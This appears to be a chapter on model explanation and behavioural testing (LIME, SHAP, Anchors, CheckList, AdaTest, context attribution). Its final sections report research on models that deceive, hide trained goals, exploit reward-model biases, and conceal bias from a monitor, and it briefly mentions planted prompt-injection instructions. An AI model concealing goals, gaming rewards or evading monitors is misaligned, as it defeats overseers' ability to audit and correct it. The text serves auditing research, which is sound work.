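Anchors mostly helped by showing people when not to guess. On the income model, students with LIME were right on about 61% of all cases and wrong on about 28%. With anchors, they were right on 43% and wrong on none. Anchors would help less than the precision figures suggest if someone had to predict every case, but they are useful where a confident mistake would be harmful. Students also answered faster with anchors, taking 13 seconds instead of 28.5 on the income model.

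After a second explanation, students with LIME were slightly more accurate than those with anchors on the income model (90% against 87%). On the rearrest model, accuracy fell to 73% with LIME and stayed at 96% with anchors. With so few students and ten test cases per round, differences of a few points mean little.

Anchors work badly for predictions that are close to a tie. The income model gave one man a 57% chance of earning more than $50,000, and his anchor needed nine of the 12 facts in his record, including his age band, race, marital status and occupation. A rule with that many conditions applies to hardly anyone else and shows only that the prediction was close. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that LIME may be more informative in such cases. They also note that two anchors with opposite predictions can apply to the same new case, though they consider this unlikely.

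A more general weakness is that Anchors measures precision on altered copies of the input, so a rule that holds for 95% of them may hold for a smaller share of real inputs. The 2018 paper replaces words with similar ones of the same grammatical type, which keeps the sentences readable. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2022) point out in *A Sea of Words* that the public software, by default, instead measures precision on sentences in which each word outside the rule has a one-half probability of being replaced by a placeholder for an unknown word. The software also looks for the shortest rule, because calculating coverage takes a lot of computation.

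The same analysis is somewhat reassuring about simple models. If a word has no effect on a model's output, an exhaustive version of the search never includes it in the anchor. For linear models, this version picks the words with the largest positive weights, after an adjustment that favours rare words.

One anchor from the photograph experiments already resembled a bug report. A system was given a picture of a dog and answered "dog" to the question "What animal is featured in this picture?" The anchor was the word "What". The system also answered "dog" to "What floor is featured in this picture?", so anyone could confirm the fault by asking one more question.

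### Changes that should make no difference

Later in 2018, the same three researchers stopped explaining predictions and searched directly for faults of this kind. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, looked for rewordings that keep a sentence's meaning but change the model's answer. (NLP, natural language processing, is the field of computing that deals with human language.)

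Their method produces paraphrases by translating a sentence into French and Portuguese and back again. It scores each paraphrase x′ of a sentence x as

S(x, x′) = min( 1, P(x′ | x) / P(x | x) )

where P(x′ | x) is the probability that the round trip produces the paraphrase and P(x | x) is the probability that it returns the original sentence. Dividing by the second makes the scores comparable between sentences. The method then turns successful paraphrases into search-and-replace rules, drops those that often change the meaning, and chooses a small set that together cause many errors. The last step is the same kind of greedy selection as LIME's submodular pick.

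Some of the resulting rules were trivial. Ending a question with two question marks instead of one made 3% of a reading-comprehension model's correct answers wrong. Changing "color" to "colour" made 2.2% of correct answers wrong for a model that answers questions about images, and changing "movie" to "film" made 2% of a review classifier's correct answers wrong.

Twenty-six people with graduate training in the field tried to write such rules themselves. Their rules overturned about 3% of correct predictions on both tasks, image questions and reviews. They then checked 20 machine-generated rules per task, which took less time than writing their own. The rules they accepted overturned 14.2% of correct predictions on image questions and 10.9% on reviews. But on average they accepted fewer than nine of the 20 rules for image questions, because the paraphrase score was often wrong about whether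 a rewording kept the meaning, so the method needs a person to reject the bad rules.

In *Are Red Roses Red?* (2019), Ribeiro, Guestrin and Singh tested whether a model's answers are consistent with one another. If a model says there is one bird in a picture, it should answer "no" when asked whether there are two. A program generated such follow-up questions from existing questions and answers. None of the seven models tested was consistent on more than 75% of them. On follow-ups that raised a count by one, the three image models were consistent only 22% to 35% of the time, whereas guessing yes or no would have given 50%. The researchers suggest this is because numbers appeared in 12.3% of the answers in the training data but in only 0.3% of the questions.

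Both papers also tried to repair the models by adding the failed cases to the training data. This worked well for errors caused by changes in spelling and wording. On image questions, the error rate on reworded cases fell from 12.6% to 1.4% with little change in ordinary accuracy. Retraining also raised the image models' consistency on program-generated follow-ups from 72–75% to about 94%, but on follow-ups written by people, it rose only from 72–74% to 76–78%. The models had apparently learned the program's style of question much better than the logic behind it. A high test score is therefore weaker evidence once a model has trained on similar cases.

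### CheckList

By 2020 the group had several tests, each for one kind of fault. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) combined them into CheckList, a general procedure for behavioural testing. They borrowed the approach from software engineers, who routinely check a program's outputs without looking at its code.

CheckList is a grid with abilities that a language task may require as rows and three types of test as columns. The paper suggests ten abilities, including vocabulary, tolerance of typing errors, negation, the order of events, fairness, and working out who did what to whom. The examples below test a program that classifies text as positive, negative or neutral, and the failure rates are for a Google service in November 2019.

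| Test type | Expected result | Example | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | A known answer to a simple case | "The food is not poor" is positive or neutral | 54.2% |
| Invariance | No change | A tweet to an airline mentions Canada instead of Cuba | 20.8% |
| Directional expectation | A change in a known direction, or at least none in the other | Adding "You are lame" does not make a tweet more positive | 34.6% |

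Minimum functionality tests need a correct answer for each case. The other two types compare a model's outputs before and after a change to the input, so testers can run them on thousands of real, unlabelled texts.

Testers can generate cases from templates instead of writing every one by hand. A template with slots for a negation, a positive verb and a thing produces sentences such as "I didn't love the food" and "I can't say I like the flight". Five negations, six verbs and 20 things make 600 sentences. A language model can suggest words for a slot, and the tester removes the unsuitable ones.

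Ribeiro and colleagues tested services sold by Microsoft, Google and Amazon, along with BERT and RoBERTa, two research models trained on film reviews. The table shows the percentage of test cases that each one failed.

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The food is not poor" | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" | 100 | 90.4 | 100 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
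| Opinion that has changed over time | 41.0 | 36.6 | 42.2 | 18.8 | 11.0 |
| Different person's name | 2.4 | 15.1 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 2.4 |
| "This aircraft is not private" (neutral) | 40.4 | 39.6 | 74.2 | 98.4 | 95.4 |

These systems are outdated, and their failure rates are no guide to current language models. But they are still good evidence that a model with high held-out accuracy can fail at basic tasks. On the film reviews set aside for testing, BERT and RoBERTa were right on 91.5% and 93.9% of the sentences that contained a negation, yet both failed some simple negation tests badly. Real reviews usually contain other clues to the writer's opinion, which the test sentences lack.

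A failure rate of 100% means only that a service failed every case built on one pattern, which may be rare in customers' texts. The research models did poorly on neutral sentences because their training data had only positive and negative labels.

Another test revealed a gender bias that would not show up in an accuracy figure. A reading-comprehension model read sentences such as "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and had to name the doctor. It wrongly chose the man 89.1% of the time, but when the roles were reversed, it wrongly chose the woman only 3.2% of the time.

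### Do testers find more bugs?

Ribeiro and colleagues spent about five hours with the Microsoft team responsible for the service in the table. The team already tested the service extensively, with its own test sets for negation and other problems. During the session, the team thought of about 30 tests, ran about 20 and found many bugs it had not known about. The researchers did not compare the session with five more hours of the team's usual testing, so the results show that bugs remained but not how much CheckList helped to find them.

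In a controlled study, eighteen people with experience in the field had two hours to test a model that decides whether two questions mean the same thing. A third of them had no help, a third received the list of abilities, and a third received the list along with the templates and word suggestions.

| Average per person | No help | List of abilities | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
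| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Bugs worth investigating | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the additional bugs people found came from using the list. The templates multiplied the number of cases by 40 but added less than one bug per person, a difference that could be due to chance with only six people in each group. Participants rated the seriousness of their own bugs, but a new person's ratings gave nearly the same totals.

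### AdaTest

CheckList still relied on people to think of ways a model might fail. Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, introduced AdaTest, which gives much of that work to a language model. By then Ribeiro, who co-invented LIME, and Lundberg, who co-invented SHAP, were colleagues at Microsoft Research, but AdaTest uses neither method.

The tester starts with a few cases on one topic. AdaTest puts about seven of them into a prompt for GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and asks for more like them. It runs the suggestions through the model under test and ranks them by how badly that model fails. The tester looks at the top few, keeps the valid ones and repeats the process. One tester started with "This is not good", which a Microsoft service correctly rated negative, and reached "I didn't think the eggs were very good", which the service rated positive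 with 94% confidence.

The division of labour matters because many of GPT-3's suggestions were not valid tests. In one round, GPT-3 generated a test in which "I am tired of being silenced" should not count as negative. A person can reject such a test at a glance but would take much longer to write the good ones.

Ten experts used both tools in eight-minute sessions and found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList. Another 24 people with no technical background looked for harmless political statements that a content-moderation model labeled toxic. They found about ten times as many with AdaTest as when they wrote the statements themselves. They always used AdaTest second, so practice may explain part of the difference. Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that practice accounts for a factor of 2.5 at most.

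The results also depended on who did the testing. When people wrote statements on behalf of the opposite political side, members of that side accepted them as things they might say about half as often as statements from their own side. A company that tests for unfair treatment of a group should therefore involve members of that group.

AdaTest also found failures that CheckList's tests had missed. In 2020, the commercial services correctly treated sentences such as "I am a black woman" as neutral. Ribeiro and colleagues warned that this did not make the services fair, only "not unfair enough to fail these simple tests". Starting from those same tests, AdaTest needed one round of suggestions to find that Microsoft's service rated "I am a racial minority" as negative. The service had also failed at most 4% of CheckList's cases on plainly positive statements, but AdaTest found that it rated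 "I really liked this place" as positive and "I really like this place" as neutral.

Fixing the bugs took several rounds. After Ribeiro and Lundberg trained a model not to treat neutral statements about immigration as negative, it then called "I oppose the Muslim ban" neutral. They found this shortcut in another round of testing and removed it with more training. On a difficult outside dataset of question pairs, training on CheckList cases lowered a model's accuracy from 44.4% to 32.9%, while repeated rounds with AdaTest raised it to 53.8%.

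### Later testing of language models

*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022), the most direct descendant of AdaTest, applied the approach to image models. Its co-authors include Lundberg and Ribeiro, who also worked on AdaTest. The tester describes a kind of picture in words, and the tool retrieves matching images from a huge public collection for the tester to label.

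CheckList's wider influence is harder to establish because its basic ideas are older. Software engineers had long tested programs as black boxes and checked whether outputs changed as expected when inputs changed. Language researchers had also built "challenge sets" for testing single abilities, as Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge. Later question sets for large language models could have come from this earlier work without CheckList.

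The same caution applies to automated auditing, in which one language model tests another. In February 2022, three months before AdaTest's publication, researchers at DeepMind described using a language model to write questions that provoked offensive replies from a chatbot. Petri, a tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, has an auditor model hold conversations with the model under test, while another model scores the transcripts. This cycle of proposing, running and scoring tests is much like AdaTest's. But Petri comes from research on harmful behaviour in AI systems, not on errors in text classifiers, so it seems more likely to have developed largely separately than to descend directly from AdaTest.

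A CheckList case has a correct answer, or a correct relation between two answers, that someone set in advance. A long conversation may have no such answer, and the result then depends on how a model scores it.

### What a behavioural test can establish

Other people can check a claim based on a behavioural test. Anyone with access to Google's 2019 service could have run the same sentences about food and counted the errors. A SHAP value is harder to dispute or confirm because it depends on the background data and the method used to fill in missing features. Testers can also rerun the same behavioural tests on each new version of a model.

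The claim covers only the kind of input tested. If a model passes 500 cases drawn at random from a template, its failure rate on that template is probably below 0.6%, but the tests give no bound on its failure rate for other wordings or for kinds of input that nobody thought to try.

A failed test also doesn't reveal the cause. Suppose the lender's model again adds 100 points by mistake for anyone who owns a home but lacks steady income. The lender writes a directional test requiring that losing steady income never raise a score, and runs it on our applicant. Her score rises from 80 to 130, so the test exposes the mistake even though no real applicant has triggered it. But the lender can't tell that the increase depends on her owning a home without repeating the test with the home entry changed as well. If the lender had written tests only about debt, the model would have passed them all.

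## Applying LIME and SHAP to large language models

When a large language model gives a wrong answer about a set of documents, a behavioural test can show how often this happens but not which document was responsible. LIME and SHAP might help to identify the document. However, unlike a loan model, which has a fixed list of features and returns a single score, a language model reads a prompt of almost any length and writes text in reply. An analyst must therefore decide what counts as a feature, what replaces a missing feature, and which number to explain.

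### Features, replacements and scores

The features can be tokens (words or pieces of words), sentences or whole documents. Smaller features locate an effect more precisely, but there are more of them, and removing them is more likely to leave text that makes no sense.

The simplest way to remove a feature is to delete it. Deleting a sentence usually leaves a readable prompt, but deleting the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a question. Some methods replace the deleted text with a mask symbol, which suits models trained to fill in blanks but gives other models an input unlike their training data. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) also tests a method that substitutes plausible alternative words. This keeps the text more natural, but the result depends on the words chosen.

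A language model writes one token at a time, after assigning a probability to every possible next token. If a lender uses it as a classifier, the analyst can explain the probability of one token, such as "approve". For a longer answer, the analyst can multiply the probabilities of its tokens to get the probability that the model would write the same answer to an altered prompt. The analyst can also have the model write a new answer to each altered prompt and measure its similarity to the original answer. This takes longer, and a measure based on shared words barely distinguishes "The loan should be approved" from "The loan should not be approved".

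### A prompt with three sentences

Suppose someone asks a model where the director of the film *Northlight* was born and supplies three sentences:

- A: "Ana Berg directed *Northlight*."
- B: "Ana Berg was born in Norway."
- C: "Berg, a Norwegian by birth, lives in Rome."

The model answers "Norway". The film, the director and all the probabilities below are invented.

| Sentences supplied | Probability of "Norway" |
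|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| A | 4% |
| B | 10% |
| C | 10% |
| A and B | 88% |
| A and C | 88% |
| B and C | 10% |
| A, B and C | 94% |

The three sentences together raise the probability by 90 percentage points. Here are three ways to give them credit:

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one sentence at a time | 84 | 6 | 6 |
| Shapley values | 54 | 18 | 18 |
| LIME, with all copies counting equally | 60 | 24 | 24 |

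Removing one sentence at a time makes the director's birthplace look unimportant, because B and C both supply it and removing either leaves the other. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) points out that real document collections may contain such duplicates, so this method is fast but less robust. The Shapley values give B and C a combined 36 points.

LIME's formula has a base value of −15.5, so it predicts an impossible probability of −15.5% when the prompt contains none of the sentences.

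### Scoring tokens and sentences one by one

Computing exact Shapley values for n features takes 2ⁿ model calls. If each sentence in a prompt is a feature, that means eight calls for three sentences and about 3 × 10²⁹ for 98 sentences. Practical methods therefore call the model on only a sample of altered prompts.

*TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) uses the tokens of the prompt as features. It removes each token in turn, and also tries a random sample of other token combinations. The language model answers each of these prompts, and TokenSHAP measures how similar the words of each new answer are to the original answer. A token's score is the average similarity when the token is present minus the average when it is absent.

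Despite the name, this calculation doesn't use the Shapley weights. Applied to all eight rows of the *Northlight* table, it gives 60, 24 and 24, the same as the equally weighted LIME formula.

Horovicz and Goldshmidt compared their estimates with exact Shapley values. Adding random token combinations to the single-token removals clearly improved the estimates only when the sample covered at least 40% of all combinations. For a 20-token prompt, the model would have to generate more than 400,000 answers.

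They also inserted random words into prompts and checked whether the original words scored higher than the inserted ones. The average gap was 0.033 with TokenSHAP, 0.019 when they asked a language model to rate the words, and 0.017 with random scores. Random scores should show almost no gap, so the 0.017 result makes this weak evidence for TokenSHAP. An inserted word may also change the answer, in which case it deserves a high score.

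*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) is closer to LIME and needs much less computation. Its features are usually the sentences of the supplied documents. For each altered prompt, it keeps each sentence with a probability of one half and records the probability p that the model assigns to the original answer, or to one statement in it. It then uses the Lasso to fit a linear formula that predicts the log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), and reports the weights. Log odds can take any value, so the formula can't predict a negative probability.

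A few calls are often enough because only a handful of sentences usually affect a given statement. In one example, a model answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a 98-sentence text, and ContextCite fitted its formula with 32 calls.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method with two small language models on news summaries and on two collections of questions. With 32 calls, it matched or beat the alternatives, which included gradients and removing one sentence at a time. Its weights became more accurate as the number of calls increased to 256.

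### Words that work together

In "Her acting never fails to impress", the words "never" and "fails" are positive only as a pair. An explanation with one number per word cannot show this, just as it could not show the loan model's bonus. Earlier methods that credit groups of features could handle only about 20 features. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) extended this to about 1,000.

SPEX writes the model's output as a sum of effects from single words, pairs and larger groups, and assumes that nearly all of these effects are close to zero. It chooses which words to mask using an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages from noisy signals. Each important group then produces its own pattern in the outputs, which SPEX uses to identify the group without testing every possible one.

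SPEX takes roughly 20,000 model calls for 100 features. The number of calls grows logarithmically with the number of features, so 1,000 features need only about 50% more. Kang and colleagues checked each explanation by using it to predict the model's output for 10,000 random masks. They found SPEX up to 20% more accurate than methods that credit single features, but warn that it can fail if many groups of features matter.

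On questions that require facts from several articles, SPEX's groups also matched the sentences that people marked as necessary. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) notes that these annotations list the sentences without showing how they relate. The match therefore supports SPEX's choice of text but not its account of how the pieces interact.

In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of calls about tenfold. They found that when a large group of words matters, smaller groups within it usually matter too. Boosted trees learn such patterns well, so ProxySPEX trains them to imitate the language model on masked prompts and extracts the important groups from the trees. Its predictions were about 15% to 25% more accurate than the Lasso's, and they kept improving with more calls after the Lasso's had levelled off.

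Butler and colleagues also cite a finding that SHAP's predictions could be worse than always guessing the average output. This is partly because the test uses random masks that hide about half of the input, while the Shapley kernel gives most weight to copies of the input with almost nothing or almost everything hidden.

| Method | Model calls for about 100 features | What it credits |
|---|---|---|
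| Exact Shapley values | 10³⁰ | Single features |
| Removing one feature at a time | 100 | Single features |
| ContextCite | 32 to 256 | Single features |
| ProxySPEX | About 2,000 | Features and groups |
| SPEX | About 20,000 | Features and groups |

Two papers from 2026 improve on these methods. In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) also train boosted trees to imitate the model, but they extract the groups with an extended version of Tree SHAP. They report smaller errors than ProxySPEX's across 54 datasets, including text, images and tables. But for language models, they could compare the results with exact values only for inputs of up to 25 features.

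*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) estimates the effect of removing each token from a prompt. The number of model calls this takes doesn't grow with the prompt's length. The method fades tokens slightly instead of deleting them, measures how the output responds in random directions, and extrapolates to full removal. Its guarantee holds only if the extrapolation's higher-order terms shrink quickly.

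The method also needs the model's gradients, so it can't explain a model that returns only text. Liaw and colleagues tested it on one prompt with 12 passages and a model with a billion parameters, and say that direct removal may be faster at that size. Even a perfect estimate would have the problem with duplicate sentences.

### Tracing an answer to its documents

Many systems search for relevant documents and add them to the prompt before the model answers. A model can cite its sources, but a cited passage may support an answer without having influenced it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish sources that support a statement from sources that caused the model to write it. If a model misinterprets a sentence, the documents may not support its answer, but attribution can still identify that sentence.

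A model judged the correctness of its own earlier answer better when it had only the sentences that ContextCite ranked highest than when it had the full text. Its new answers were also more accurate when it wrote them from those sentences alone.

ContextCite was particularly good at finding planted instructions, such as a line in a web page telling the model to ignore its user's question. It ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time. These attacks are a favourable case because a successful one has a large effect on the answer. ContextCite also ranks some sentence first even when nothing was planted, so the 95% figure doesn't measure how often a person would have to review harmless text.

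Attribution is less reliable for telling whether an answer came from the documents or from what the model learned in training. *Cited but Unused* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.59 to 0.67 for methods that score whole passages, where guessing gives 0.5. Comparing the model's probabilities at the disputed token with and without the documents raised the AUC to 0.79.

The rule for reading the scores can add to the problem. One rule in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) counts a passage as used if it receives at least an equal share of the total credit. At least one passage always meets this standard, even if the model would have given the same answer without any of the passages.

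### Finding words that sway a decision

The same methods can show which words in a prompt push a model towards a particular answer. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) treats 100 adjectives as features and estimates their effects with Kernel SHAP.

Kang and colleagues used SPEX to examine a mistake by GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024. They changed the trolley problem so that the trolley was heading away from the five people on the track, which left no reason to pull the lever. The model still gave the wrong answer 92.1% of the time.

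SHAP assigned the most negative scores to the two appearances of "trolley". SPEX found that both appearances, together with "pulling" and "lever", had a negative combined effect. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle. An analyst could test this by describing the same situation without those words.

### Can a lender explain a language model?

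*Position*, a paper by Guo, Wu and Yiu for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, argues that current methods can't satisfy financial regulators' explainability requirements for language models. It gives three technical reasons: SHAP requires too much computation, LIME is unstable, and the reasoning that models write is unreliable.

Their argument about computation applies to exact SHAP values with tokens as features. ContextCite needs less computation because it uses sampling and treats sentences as features. A lender can also treat each entry in a loan file as one feature. Twelve entries have 4,096 coalitions, so an exact calculation is possible, though it may take too much computation to run for every applicant. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) describes an efficient way to apply SHAP to language models that classify financial tables.

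Instability is a better objection. More calls to the model reduce LIME's sampling error, but the explanation still depends on whether the analyst treats tokens or sentences as features, and whether they delete or mask them. A language model may also respond differently when the same loan file is reworded or reordered. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* treats this sensitivity as a factor in whether such a system is fit for use.

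Even so, Guo and colleagues' conclusion is too strong. Neither Regulation B nor the GDPR requires SHAP or LIME, and a lender can test a proposed reason by changing one entry and rerunning the model. They also note that 72% of UK financial firms use AI, but this is weak evidence of how many use language models in lending.

*Shapley in Context* (2026) concludes, by contrast, that users can "confidently" rely on its attributions for financial text. Its method draws on financial expertise, which may make the explanations more useful to analysts. But it may also make them match what analysts expect even when the model used different information.

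### Asking the model for its reasons

The usual alternative to computing an attribution is to ask the model to explain its answer. This takes one call to the model, works even when the model's internals are secret, and produces sentences instead of a long list of weights. A written explanation can also describe how several facts combine. Many models already write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer.

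Financial firms also use language models to turn SHAP values into written explanations for staff. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026) warns that these explanations can be plausible without being faithful to the model that made the decision.

Guo and colleagues cite experiments in which models' explanations of their own answers rarely mentioned what had influenced those answers. Only 1 of 426 explanations for biased answers mentioned the feature of the prompt that caused the bias. When models had learned reward hacks, which are ways to get a high score without doing the task as intended, their explanations mentioned the hacks less than 2% of the time.

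These figures come from cases where researchers already knew what had influenced the model, so they don't show how often written reasons are wrong in ordinary use. Other models may do better or worse. But the figures are strong evidence that a lender can't rule out an influence, such as an applicant's sex, just because the model's explanation doesn't mention it.

If the model's stated reason for refusing an applicant is her debts, the lender can lower the debt figure and run the model again. An approval would support the explanation, but a second refusal wouldn't disprove it. Something else in the file may have been enough for a refusal by itself, just as sentence C was enough to supply the birthplace when sentence B was missing.

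## Why input attributions do not reveal goals, deception or internal algorithms

A model's written reasons can leave out what influenced it, and safety researchers worry most about models that might do this to conceal something. They want to know whether a model pursues a goal its developers did not intend, and whether its statements contradict its own internal information. LIME and SHAP don't rely on the model's account of itself, but they measure only how outputs change with inputs, which isn't enough to answer either question.

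### Different algorithms with the same outputs

The formula for interventional SHAP, v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)], uses only the outputs of the model f. Two networks that give the same output for every input therefore get the same SHAP values, even if their internal algorithms differ.

Two networks could compute the earlier score, the larger of income and savings, in different ways. One compares the two numbers and returns the larger. The other adds them, adds the gap between them and halves the result. For an income of 51 and savings of 50, the second computes (51 + 50 + 1) / 2 = 51, the same score as the first. With a baseline of zero, exact SHAP gives both networks the same shares as before, 26 for income and 25 for savings.

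Lundberg and Lee's Deep SHAP can give different attributions for these two networks because it works backwards through each network's own steps. It gives 26 and 25 for the network that compares the numbers, but 51 and 0 for the one that adds and halves. This shows that the networks work differently, but neither pair of numbers describes an algorithm, and the 51 and 0 are just a poor approximation of the SHAP values.

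This limit is fairly harmless by itself, because if two networks gave the same output for every input, neither would be more dangerous than the other. But nobody can test every input to a language model, and knowing how it computes its answers could help people predict what it will do with untested inputs.

### Conditions that the test inputs never meet

Suppose a model g behaves exactly like f unless the prompt contains a certain phrase:

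g(z) = f(z) + t(z) · h(z)

Here t(z) is 1 if the phrase is present and 0 if it is not, and h(z) is the change in output that the phrase causes. If the phrase appears in neither the case nor the background data, and mixing them can't create it, then t is 0 for every input that SHAP tries:

v_g(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ] + E[ t(x_S, X_R) · h(x_S, X_R) ] = v_f(S) + 0

φᵢ(g) = φᵢ(f) for every feature i

The second line follows because the Shapley formula uses only the coalition values. LIME has the same limitation, since deleting words from a prompt doesn't normally add a new phrase. So even a perfectly accurate attribution doesn't show what g does when the prompt contains the phrase.

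The algebra doesn't cover conditions that mixing can create, such as owning a home without steady income in the earlier loan example.

Attribution can still help explain strange behaviour that someone has already seen. Suppose an analyst has a prompt containing the phrase, which adds a fixed 40 points to the output. If no background prompt contains the phrase, SHAP attributes all 40 points to it. Like attribution, behavioural tests miss the phrase unless someone thinks to include it.

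### Mistakes and lies

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve some outcome. A false statement isn't enough to show deception, because the model may just be wrong.

Suppose two models process a loan file that records a missed payment, and both output that the applicant has never missed one. The first misread the file, while the second represented the missed payment internally but still gave a false answer. If both models assign the same probability to that statement for every altered copy of the prompt, LIME and SHAP produce the same explanation for both.

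In practice, the two models would often react differently to some of the changes. Suppose the prompt also mentions a bonus for every approved loan. Deleting that sentence might lead the lying model to report the missed payment but leave the mistaken model's error unchanged. An attribution for the lying model would then assign credit to the sentence, which would be a useful clue.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda recommend experiments of this kind, in which researchers change the prompt and see how the model's behaviour changes. They also show that the results can be ambiguous, because some prompts seem to change what a model treats as true. A sentence that appears to cause a lie may instead have caused an honest mistake.

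One of their examples is an earlier study in which researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications for a second copy of the model, which made the decision. The training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality in the summary. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured groups in more critical language.

An input attribution could probably show that nationality affected the summary, which is the main thing a regulator would need to know. It couldn't show whether the model was planning to hide the bias or had merely learned to write that way. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda expect the latter in such a narrow task, but say that finding out would require further investigation.

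### Steps that are not in the prompt

An attribution can credit only parts of the input. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". An attribution could credit "Dallas" and "capital" but not "Texas", which isn't in the prompt. It therefore couldn't show whether the model first identified the state or had memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

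Lindsey and colleagues found evidence of both. They looked for patterns in the model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. Researchers usually call these patterns "features", although they are not inputs. One route to the answer went through a pattern for Texas, and another went directly from Dallas to Austin. When they replaced the Texas pattern with the one for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

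Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Patterns for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began the second line, and suppressing "rabbit" made it write a line that ended in "habit". They found such patterns in about half of the poems they examined. An attribution for "rabbit" might assign a high score to "grab it", but it wouldn't show that the model had prepared the rhyme before starting the line.

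Sometimes looking at the inputs is enough to raise suspicion. In another test, the model was asked to multiply the cosine of a large number by 5 and told that someone had worked out the answer as 4. The model can't calculate that cosine directly, so it wrote out steps that led to 4. When Lindsey and colleagues changed the suggested answer, the model's answer changed to match. A high attribution score for the suggestion would have revealed the same dependence. The internal analysis also showed that the model had worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5 to get a false value of 0.8 for the cosine.

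### Giving credit to internal parts

The players in Shapley's rule can be parts of a model rather than its inputs. In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) applied the rule to the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, an image-recognition network. A filter is a part of the network that responds to the same visual pattern anywhere in an image. A coalition's value was the network's accuracy when only the filters in it worked normally and every other filter always returned its average output.

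Removing the ten filters with the highest Shapley values reduced accuracy from 74% to 38%. Removing the top 20 reduced it to 8%, while removing 20 random filters made no difference. Ghorbani and Zou also found a few filters responsible for a face-analysis network's errors on Black women. Switching those filters off reduced the disparity without much loss of accuracy.

An input attribution can't support this kind of repair. But the filters' Shapley values show only which filters matter, so someone still has to find out what those filters do. The values also depend on how the researchers remove a filter, just as SHAP values depend on what replaces a missing feature.

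Activation patching tests one part at a time. A researcher runs a network on two prompts, copies one part's activations from the first run into the second, and measures how the output changes. Testing every part this way takes many runs, so attribution patching estimates the effect of changing an activation from a to a′ as

(a′ − a) · ∂f/∂a

Expected gradients, the method from the COVID-19 audit, also multiplies a difference by a gradient, but for pixels instead of activations. The estimate is fast, but it can be wrong when the output doesn't change linearly between a and a′.

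Anthropic's attribution graphs trace influence from one internal part of a model to the next. Lindsey and colleagues trained a replacement model that uses 30 million patterns, many of which people can label, to imitate parts of the original network. Each graph shows how the patterns active on a single prompt influence one another and the answer.

The graph therefore describes a local surrogate model, as LIME's formula does, and it can misrepresent the original in the same way. Lindsey and colleagues add error terms to account for the difference between the two models, but nobody can interpret these terms. They then test the main claims they draw from the graph by changing patterns in the original network, which is a stronger check than a good fit alone.

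The method gave the researchers satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. It also treats as fixed the model's attention patterns, which determine what information moves between words, so in the cosine example it couldn't show why the model attended to the suggested answer.

### Searching for a hidden objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to conceal a goal, then tested whether auditors could discover it. The goal was to exploit biases in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The model learned about these biases from fictional documents, then practised exploiting some of them, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. It also began to exploit biases it had not practised exploiting. The researchers penalised it during training for mentioning any of the biases.

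*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of auditors found the model's goal. An input attribution would probably have helped little. It might have shown that a question about soup led to the answer "chocolate", but not that the model added chocolate to soup and an extra verse to a poem for the same reason.

Lindsey and colleagues later examined the same model and found a pattern that represented the reward-model biases. It was active in all 100 short chat prompts they tried, but in only one when they removed the chat formatting. Suppressing this and related patterns cut the probability of the extra verse from about 48% to 12%. This is good evidence that the patterns affected the model's behaviour, but it doesn't show how easily an auditor could have found them, because the researchers already knew the model's goal.

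Sheshadri and colleagues compared auditing tools on 56 models. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests, and had been trained not to admit it. The auditor, also a language model, could chat with the model under test and use one additional tool. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
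| None | 35.5% |
| Another model writes passages for the tested model to continue | 58.0% |
| Another model sets up chats in which the tested model writes the user's message | 53.2% |
| Another model chooses the opening words of the tested model's answers | 51.6% |
| Changing activations to make the tested model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools generated many varied prompts, much as AdaTest does, and needed no access to the models' activations. Two popular internal methods gave little benefit: sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into patterns, and the logit lens, which reads intermediate activations as if they were the final output. Sparse autoencoders helped with some models, though. For one that opposed AI regulation, they raised the auditor's successes from 1 to 8 out of 16 runs, but two of the prompting tools raised them to 15.

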